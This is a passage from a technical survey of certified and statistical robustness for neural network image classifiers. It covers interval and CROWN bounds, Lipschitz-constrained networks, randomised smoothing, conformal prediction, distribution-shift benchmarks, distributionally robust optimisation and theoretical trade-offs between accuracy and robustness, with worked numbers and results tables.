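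The other cause is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights along a straight line and worked out the degree of the polynomials needed to describe the output bound. For intervals the degree is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear. The upper line in CROWN and Fast-Lin has slope u/(u − l), a fraction that depends on the weights, and the complexity compounds with every layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their formula allows a degree of up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

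In experiments on four datasets, intervals did best in every comparison but one, where CROWN-IBP (R) was 0.7 points better. Changing the starting weights, learning rate or optimiser did not alter the pattern. This fits the explanation, but the bounds differ in several ways at once. In a more direct test, the researchers widened the intervals before each ReLU, in one version by a constant amount and in others by a smaller amount that jumped as the weights changed. At one setting, the constant version trained a digit network to 77.3% certified accuracy, while the version with the most jumps reached 11.3%, roughly the score for always answering "one". The jumping version's bounds were strictly tighter, so loose bounds cannot explain its failure. With only a few jumps, however, certified accuracy was 79.6%, so the benefit of tighter bounds can outweigh the harm from a little discontinuity.

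No comparable test exists for sensitivity alone. The team also tried to repair the existing bounds, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and no repaired bound beat intervals. The paradox concerns training with a single bound, and a schedule that starts with CROWN-IBP bounds and ends with intervals can often beat intervals alone. De Palma and colleagues later found that a mixed loss closer to the worst-case loss did not necessarily train a better network. They estimated the worst case by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong class. The best network at 2/255 came from a loss above this estimate, and the best at 8/255 came from a loss below it.

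### Certified accuracy in 2026 and the cost of the proofs

Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six networks for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts, which is the most a better tool could prove.

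| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
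| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the computing time needed for proofs affects which network looks best. The wide network has higher clean accuracy and may well be the more robust of the two, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower because the tool ran out of time on 1,433 images. Across all six networks, the 2,994 timeouts used about 832 hours of computing, or nearly five weeks, without establishing whether the networks were robust on those images. Complete verification also took too much computing for Kaulen and colleagues to run it for every setting in their search, so they had to use an incomplete method that needs less.

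The competition used 60 of these problems, chosen to include many hard ones, with an average time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38, proving 27 safe and finding counterexamples for 11. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, so on these networks proving that an image is safe is the computationally demanding part.

Faster verification tools would hardly help at 8/255, because certified accuracy would rise by only 1.34 points even if every timeout became a proof. The standard network misclassifies 42.81% of unaltered images, and about another 20% have a counterexample within the allowed changes. The 2021 interval-trained network had a certified accuracy of 34.97%, so certified accuracy has risen by only about half a point since then, although clean accuracy has risen by eight. The record adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at this ε. That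 figure is only an upper bound, but the gap is so large that certified training must lose a lot of robustness that is achievable in practice.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

Interval analysis itself might be limiting certified training. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved two theorems about its limits in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. The more general one shows that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Retraining can remove a particular failure, for example by using zero weights in place of 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), which always equals zero, but no choice of weights removes every failure.

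The other theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer. The network must classify a set of points correctly, along with everything within a distance α of each point. The points are at least 2 apart and α (here a distance, not the weight in MTL-IBP) is less than 1, so the regions do not overlap and the requirement is consistent. Mirman and colleagues showed that for every such α there is a set of points for which intervals cannot prove any one-hidden-layer network robust. The number of points needed grows at most in proportion to 1/α.

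An earlier theorem, which Jovanović and colleagues attribute to Baader and colleagues (2020), shows that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This is compatible with the result above because the theorem allows a small error and lets the designer choose a network for each function.

These results do not explain the 35% on CIFAR-10. The networks in the table have more than one hidden layer, and α,β-CROWN, which certified them, is not restricted to intervals. The theorems rule out a perfect interval method, but they do not establish how much accuracy is lost on real images.

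### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to design the network so that its outputs cannot change quickly. Suppose the list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of L, with distances measured in the ordinary straight-line way (the ℓ2 norm). An input change of length d then moves the scores by a total length of at most L·d. If the correct class's score changes by a and a rival's by b, then

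a² + b² ≤ (L·d)²

The lead can shrink by at most |a| + |b|. For a fixed a² + b², this sum is largest when the two changes are equal in size, and it is then √2·L·d. So if the correct class leads every rival by at least m, no change shorter than

m / (√2·L)

can alter the prediction. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the prediction is safe against any change shorter than 0.42. With L = 3, the distance falls to 0.14.

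To bound L, a program multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases distances, so it contributes a factor of 1. The resulting bound can be very loose. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) is always 0, but each layer has a norm of √5, so the bound is 5. Designers therefore have to keep the norms small during training. The program must also avoid underestimating the norms. Power iteration, a common method, approaches the norm from below, so Murray uses a method that approaches it from above. He also computes a separate constant for each pair of classes instead of using √2·L for every pair.

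The check takes milliseconds per input. Murray ran it on a full test set of 500,000 physics records, and other researchers have applied such checks to models with a billion parameters. Accuracy is harder to achieve than speed. Murray's counts of false certificates imply that the exact-arithmetic check certified roughly 8,200 of 10,000 clothing images at a distance of 0.25, but only about 4,700 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 0.141. The networks may have misclassified some of the certified images, since the check shows only that the answer is stable. The networks came from earlier work on formally verified software, so they may not be the most accurate of their kind.

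These results are not comparable with the ones for 2/255 and 8/255. A distance of 0.141 allows a change of 36 levels to one colour value, but less than one level per value if the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Designers can also build networks with a known limit on how much each score can move relative to the largest change in any input value. If that limit is 1, changing every value by up to ε moves each score by at most ε, so a lead above 2ε proves that the prediction will stay the same. SortNet, a 2022 design of this type, reached 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 54.84% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is about five points higher than that of the 2026 MTL-IBP network, and its clean accuracy is about two points lower. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, much lower than MTL-IBP's.

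## Guarantees from random sampling and held-out data

Tools that compute bounds or split cases often run out of time or prove nothing on large networks, but statistical methods only need to run the network. Randomised smoothing runs it on many noisy copies of an input and guarantees that no small change to the input can alter the answer. This guarantee can fail only if the noise, which the certifying program draws itself, happens to be unrepresentative. Conformal prediction runs the network on held-out examples and guarantees how often a set of candidate answers will contain the correct one. This guarantee depends on future data resembling the held-out examples, which they often don't.

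### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, the base classifier, and build a new one from it. A program makes many copies of an image x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and runs f on each copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose for a noisy copy:

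g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ∼ N(0, σ²I)

Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that g returns the same class for every image whose straight-line (ℓ2) distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.5, pA is at least 0.99 and pB is at most 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Colour values run from 0 to 1 here, so a change of length 1 could move a single value across its whole range, 100 values by 25 levels out of 255 each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

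The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Take a change δ of length d. The only known fact about f is that it returns class A for 99% of the noisy copies of x, so the proof has to allow for the other 1% being wherever it does the most harm. After the change, the cloud of noisy copies is centred on x + δ instead of x. The points that become relatively more common are the ones furthest in the direction of δ. The worst possible f therefore gives the wrong class exactly there, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For 99% of the original cloud to lie on the near side, this boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from x, or 1.16 when σ is 0.5. Once the centre has moved a distance d towards it, the share of the cloud still on the near side is

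Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

Class A keeps 91% of the cloud for a change of length 0.5 and 63% for a change of length 1. Its share falls to 50% at length 1.16, where it loses its majority. With any other base classifier that has the same pA, class A keeps at least as much of the cloud.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is the best possible. For any change longer than the radius, some base classifier with the same class probabilities at x gives a different smoothed answer after the change. Earlier guarantees for the same procedure had smaller radii.

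The theorem holds for any f, including networks of any size or design, because averaging over noise makes even a very erratic function change gradually. Specifically, Φ⁻¹ of each class's smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. However, the certificate covers only g, and f itself may be as fragile as before.

### Sampling, abstention and cost

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certifying program estimates it. In the standard procedure, the program first runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class. It then runs f on 100,000 new copies and counts how many get that class. A standard formula for confidence intervals converts the count into a lower bound on pA that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%. The program sets pB to 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). It abstains if the lower bound is one half or less.

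The number of samples limits the certified radius. If all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on pA is only 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ, or about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. This cap would apply even if f gave the same answer for every possible image, which would make g perfectly robust. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about 2.2, and a tenth as many would lower it to 1.6.

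With a failure probability of 0.1% per image, up to ten of every 10,000 attempts can be expected to produce a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026), which describes networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, calls this unacceptable where security is critical, and adds that lowering the failure probability takes many more samples. The second point seems overstated, because when all the copies agree, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. With the same number of samples, the cap on the radius falls from 1.9 to 1.8. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depended on the failure probability.

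The computation per image is a more serious drawback. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 validation images takes more than 1,500 processor-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

A user who wants only a prediction, without a radius, needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. The program abstains if the most common class is not clearly ahead of the next one, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change just shorter than the certified radius, which cannot make another class the most likely one but can bring the top two so close together that the program abstains most of the time.

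### Denoising and the results on ImageNet

Noise with σ = 0.5 changes an ImageNet photograph far more than the attacks it protects against. A photograph has 150,528 colour values, so the noise has a typical length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of at most 1.9. An ordinary classifier is not trained on such grainy pictures and usually fails on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images. Their best ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. At the time, smoothing was the only method that could certify anything on full-size ImageNet photographs.

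Other researchers put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two together count as the base classifier f. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step, which they learn to do by removing known amounts of noise from real images. The team picked the step whose noise level matched σ, ran the model once and passed the result to a classifier that others had trained. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best, without any new training.

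Running all the remaining steps gave sharper pictures but lower accuracy, because the model added details that were not in the original. At high noise, even a single step can add features of the wrong class. This may be why the method reached only 13.1% at a radius of 3, compared with 23.4% for a method from 2021.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four radii.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
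|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| rRCM (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Dual smoothing (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The third row comes from Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They trained a single network to produce similar internal representations for the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and then to classify the image, so no separate denoiser is necessary. They report gains over diffusion denoising at every radius, but they compared their network with their own rerun of that method, which used a smaller classifier. Carlini and colleagues' published figures for diffusion denoising are higher than the new network's at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.5 and 2.0 the new network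 is ahead by two or three points, which is not a clear lead, since a test on 500 images has a standard error of about two points. The speed is a more convincing improvement. The new network took 1 minute 41 seconds per image for 100,000 copies, while diffusion denoising took 3 minutes 52 seconds for 10,000. A more elaborate diffusion method took 52 minutes.

In the first two rows, the researchers chose the best σ separately for each radius, so no single classifier has all the accuracies in a row. With σ = 0.25, diffusion denoising certifies 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 but nothing at 1.0, because 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.8. With σ = 1, it certifies 29.5% at 2.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ for each image instead. The theorem no longer holds if an attacker can change σ by changing the image, so a second smoothed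 classifier picks σ, and its own certificate guarantees that the choice is stable. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their failure probabilities are added together.

Dual smoothing has a modest benefit on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues found that diffusion denoising with σ fixed at 0.5 did better up to a radius of 1.5, with certified accuracies of 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the three smaller radii, but could not certify any inputs at 2.0. Dual smoothing covers all four radii with one classifier, but takes about 60% more computation.

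Some researchers measure progress by the average certified radius over all test images, counting a misclassified image as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. A classifier that always answers "cat" is correct on every cat image however much the image is perturbed, so its certified radius on those images is limited only by σ and the number of samples. Sun, Mao and colleagues also found that training methods that raised the average made networks less robust on hard images.

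In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) observe that denoised pictures differ from the photographs the classifier learned from, more so as σ rises. They use a search like PGD to find noise that the denoiser handles badly, then train the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

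In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation. They approximate the network by a linear function near the image, work out how noise would spread through it, and draw samples from the resulting distribution over classes. They report stronger certificates than standard smoothing with about a tenth of the computation, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices.

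But the confidence bound for these certificates covers the error from drawing a limited number of samples, not the difference between the linear function and the real network. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification, but their linear approximation is meant for small changes, and noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 even on a CIFAR-10 image. Until someone checks the certificates against ordinary sampling on a large scale, they are not equivalent to those of the 2019 theorem.

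### When every pixel may change

Smoothing naturally covers changes of limited total length, whereas most of the results in earlier sections allow every colour value to change by up to ε. If an image has d values, changing all of them by ε gives a change of length ε√d. A certified radius R therefore covers changes to every value only up to ε = R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points out. On ImageNet, √d is 388, so a radius of 1 allows every value to change by about two thirds of one grey level.

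Smoothing is still competitive for small images and small changes. On CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 corresponds to a length of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of test images at a radius of 0.5 after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. The best network in the 2026 competition benchmark for certified training had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, but its clean accuracy was about eight points lower than the smoothed classifier's. The comparison slightly favours smoothing because its classifier was trained on a much larger set of photographs. Without the extra data, smoothing certified 63.8%.

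At 8/255 the required length is 1.74. Smoothing with the dual method of Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, compared with 35.49% for certified training at 8/255.

The usual ε of 4/255 on ImageNet corresponds to a length of 6.1. Certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 1.6, even if all 100,000 copies agreed. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested noise of about this strength on 250 photographs. At a radius of zero, the best method confirmed the correct class for only 46.8% of them with σ = 1.5 and 32.0% with σ = 2. Few of these images would have all 100,000 copies agree, so certified accuracy at 4/255 would be much lower.

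Several teams investigated whether a different kind of noise would help. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that if noise protects every base classifier against changes of ε per value, its standard deviation must grow in proportion to ε√d on nearly all pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved a matching limit on the radius for a large class of noise distributions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for any method that uses only the probability of correct classification under noise, and showed that Gaussian noise is optimal up to a constant factor.

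The theorems establish how much noise is necessary, but they do not show that images cannot tolerate that much. Cohen and colleagues had noticed that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 56 by 56 one and divides the noise by four, so the larger image can take four times the noise and still show the same coarse content. R and √d are then both four times as large, so ε stays the same. Higher resolution therefore need not weaken the per-pixel guarantee, but it does not strengthen it either. A method could exceed this limit only by using more information about f than its class probabilities under one kind of noise.

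### Conformal prediction

Many users care more about how far to trust an answer on ordinary data than about hostile changes. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Like smoothing, the method works with any model.

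Suppose a hospital has a classifier for skin lesions and 99 labelled images that were not used in training, and it wants 90% coverage. For each of these calibration images, it computes a score that is high when the model does badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis. It takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the prediction set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.8, which means every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. The set may contain one diagnosis for an easy image and three or four for a difficult one.

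The proof only involves counting. Together with the new image, there are 100 images. If they all come from the same source in no particular order, the new image's true score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true diagnosis is in the set exactly when its score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is at most 90. The probability is therefore 90%, or slightly more if scores can tie. In general, with n calibration points and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

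k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Nothing in the argument requires the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be meaningful. A poor model also gets 90% coverage, but its sets are large.

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over patients. A hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for everyone. With 99 calibration points, its actual coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points and about a 6% chance of being below 85%. With 9,999 points the standard deviation is 0.3 points, so more calibration data largely solves this problem.

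The coverage is still an average over patients, however much data the hospital collects. If 80% of patients are easy cases with 97.5% coverage and the other 20% are hard cases with 60% coverage, the overall coverage is exactly 90%. That figure would badly mislead a doctor with a hard case. The hospital can calibrate separately for groups it can identify in advance, such as age bands, as long as each group has enough calibration images, but it cannot do this for every individual. For predicting a number from continuous inputs, Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Non-Parametric Regression*, proved that a method which guarantees the coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, must give intervals of infinite expected length.

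The counting argument also fails if the new image comes from a different source. Suppose the hospital lends its system to a clinic with an older camera, where only 75% of the true scores are below 0.8. Coverage there is 75%, but the clinic cannot tell this from the prediction sets without checking the diagnoses. An attacker can lower coverage further by altering images until the true diagnoses drop out of the sets. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the new data. This requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and it assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed.

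*RRISE* combines the two statistical methods to avoid the many thousands of runs per image that smoothing takes. A second network learns to predict the smoothed class probabilities directly, and a single conformal calibration turns its predictions into radii. These radii are reliable on average over images like the calibration images, whereas the failure probability in ordinary smoothing applies separately to each image, however unusual. The conformal guarantee is therefore weak against an attacker who chooses which images to submit.

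### Measuring distribution shift

Researchers have measured how much accuracy models lose when new data differ from old data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as possible, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so people had not simply tuned them to the old test images. The new images were apparently slightly harder.

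Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied larger shifts in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as a new hospital, a new camera location or a later year. They also measured accuracy on new examples from the training sources, to separate the effect of the shift from ordinary errors. In one dataset, a network trained to recognise tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital it had not seen. In another, a model that detects toxic online comments had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but 56.0% on the worst group when comments were grouped by the demographic identity they mentioned and whether they were toxic.

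Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a surprisingly regular pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They compared many models' accuracy on ordinary test data and on shifted data, using variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. On many of these shifts the models fell close to a straight line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

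Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the smoothing theorem. If a were 1 and b were −0.5, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy would have 78% accuracy on the shifted data, and one with 99% would have 97%. When models fall on such a line, the best way to improve accuracy on the shifted data is to raise ordinary accuracy. This supports the view that measurement and scale are enough, at least for these shifts.

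Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation on the tumour dataset, where models with similar ordinary accuracy differed widely in accuracy at the new hospital. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained are a more extreme case. Their test scores were nearly equal, but their accuracy on reordered sentences varied widely.

Some models lie well above the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both had 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, but on sketches of the same classes CLIP had 60.2% and the standard network 25.2%. The main reason is probably the variety of CLIP's training data. That variety also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because CLIP had presumably seen many sketches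 during training, so they may not have been much of a shift for it.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question whether the benchmarks include the shifts that matter most. A model may rely on a misleading cue, for example by recognising a cow from the grass around it. If a shift breaks that cue, the models that rely on it most should have higher ordinary accuracy but lower accuracy under the shift. On most popular benchmarks, however, the two accuracies rise together, and Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a model depends on such cues. A good result on them is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well under a shift that reverses a cue.

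### Distributionally robust optimisation

Instead of measuring the loss after a shift, an engineer can try to train for it. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the weights θ by solving

min_θ max_(Q∈U) E_((x,y)∼Q) [ L(θ, x, y) ]

where L is the loss and U is a chosen set of data distributions, usually ones close to the training distribution P. Adversarial training has the same structure, but there the inner maximum changes each image separately. Here it changes how common different kinds of examples are. If the training finds weights with a low worst-case value, the average loss is equally low for every distribution in U.

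The choice of U largely determines the result. Suppose 90% of the training data come from a group with an average loss of 0.2 and 10% from a group with an average loss of 1.0. Ordinary training uses the average over all the data, which is 0.28. If U contains every mixture of the two groups, the worst case is the second group alone, with a loss of 1.0. If U contains only mixtures with at most 30% from the second group, the worst-case loss is 0.44.

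U can also be defined without groups, by limiting how far the weight of any example may move from its original value of 1. If the average squared change in weight is at most ρ, and no weight becomes negative, the worst-case loss is

E_P[L] + √(ρ · Var_P(L))

so the training penalises variation in the loss as well as its average. With ρ = 0.25, the two groups give 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 0.40, which corresponds to raising the second group's share from 10% to 25%. This version gives extra weight to whatever has a high loss, including examples with wrong labels, like those the sceptical radiologist found among the chest X-rays. A larger U therefore protects against more shifts, but it can also make the model concentrate on noise.

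Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) used the version with groups in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and found another difficulty. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people were men. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group was about 41%, and minimising the worst group's loss did not improve it. A large network can fit every training example, so the training loss was near zero in every group and minimising the largest of these losses changed little. When the researchers also penalised large weights heavily, worst-group accuracy rose to about 87%, and average accuracy fell only slightly.

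Two results in *WILDS* show why U needs to contain the shift that actually occurs. For the toxic comments, the groups in the test data were also present in training, and minimising the worst group's loss raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. For the tumour images, the groups were the training hospitals, and the test hospital was not a mixture of them. The same method reached 68.4% accuracy there, no better than the 70.3% from ordinary training.

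## What robustness costs in accuracy, data, size and computation

Robust networks tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, and to need more data, parameters and computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known methods remain fragile: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation even with enough data, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. Theorists have proved results relevant to all four, but nearly always for simplified data, so what a theorem implies for photographs depends on its assumptions.

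### A problem where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d. If d is 10,000, η is 0.03, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time.

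The average of the weak features is much more informative. It has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. Its sign matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.87% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

If an attacker moves every feature by 2η against the label, the average of the weak features has mean −ηy, and its sign matches the label with probability Φ(−3), or 0.13%. With 10,000 weak features, 2η is only 0.06, which hardly affects a strong feature of 1 or −1.

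Tsipras and colleagues proved that no other way of combining the features avoids this. A classifier with an ordinary error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ against such an attacker. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature is −1 but whose weak features follow the distribution for label 1. Without an attacker, these inputs are the 5% of positive examples whose strong feature is wrong. An attacker can create the same combination by moving the weak features of the 95% of negative examples whose strong feature is right. No classifier can distinguish the two cases, so predicting 1 is correct for the natural inputs and wrong for the attacked ones. A classifier that predicts −1 often enough to add one percentage point of ordinary error gains 19 points of robust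 accuracy.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a common linear method and slightly stronger weak features, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training finds the 95% classifier. More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the distribution itself. Consistent with this, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy in their experiments on full datasets of real images, though it sometimes improved it when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits.

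### How far apart real images lie

The conflict arises because an attacker can make examples of one class look like examples of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether this is possible for real images. For each image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

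| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy training images, the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 54 levels out of 255 in the colour value where they differ most. An attacker who can change each colour value in both images by up to 8 levels therefore cannot make them identical.

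Yang and colleagues then proved that if examples from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to all changes smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest example. An example changed by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. The problem Tsipras and colleagues studied has no such r, because Gaussian noise can shift a weak feature by any amount. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not the task itself.

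Constructing the classifier in this proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but the separation was measured only on collected images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The separation is also less surprising than it looks, because images with thousands of colour values rarely come close to each other by chance. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a few of the changes allowed in CIFAR-10 research alter what people see, so perfect robustness at 8/255 is not quite the right goal.

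The experiments are more persuasive about the training methods. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but 43.5% on test images. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting. Dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, without reducing ordinary accuracy, but it did not help standard adversarial training. Later progress supports their view, since the record CIFAR-10 network is almost as accurate on unaltered images as an ordinary one. But it was also trained on far more images, which might have helped an ordinary network too.

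### Why robust learning can take more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which a single training example is enough for high accuracy but not for robustness. Suppose each example has 10,000 features. Each feature has a mean of either 1 or −1 in the positive class and the opposite mean in the negative class, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner sees one positive example and uses its feature values as weights. To classify a new example, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum.

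For a new positive example, this sum averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. The weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 features. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.25 prevents this cancellation by pushing every feature against its weight, noise included. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 40,700, so the attack lowers the sum by about 10,200, and the classifier does no better than guessing.

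If the learner knew the true means, the weights would all be 1 or −1, and the attack would lower the sum by only 2,500. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, which is enough to classify more than 99% of new examples correctly under the attack.

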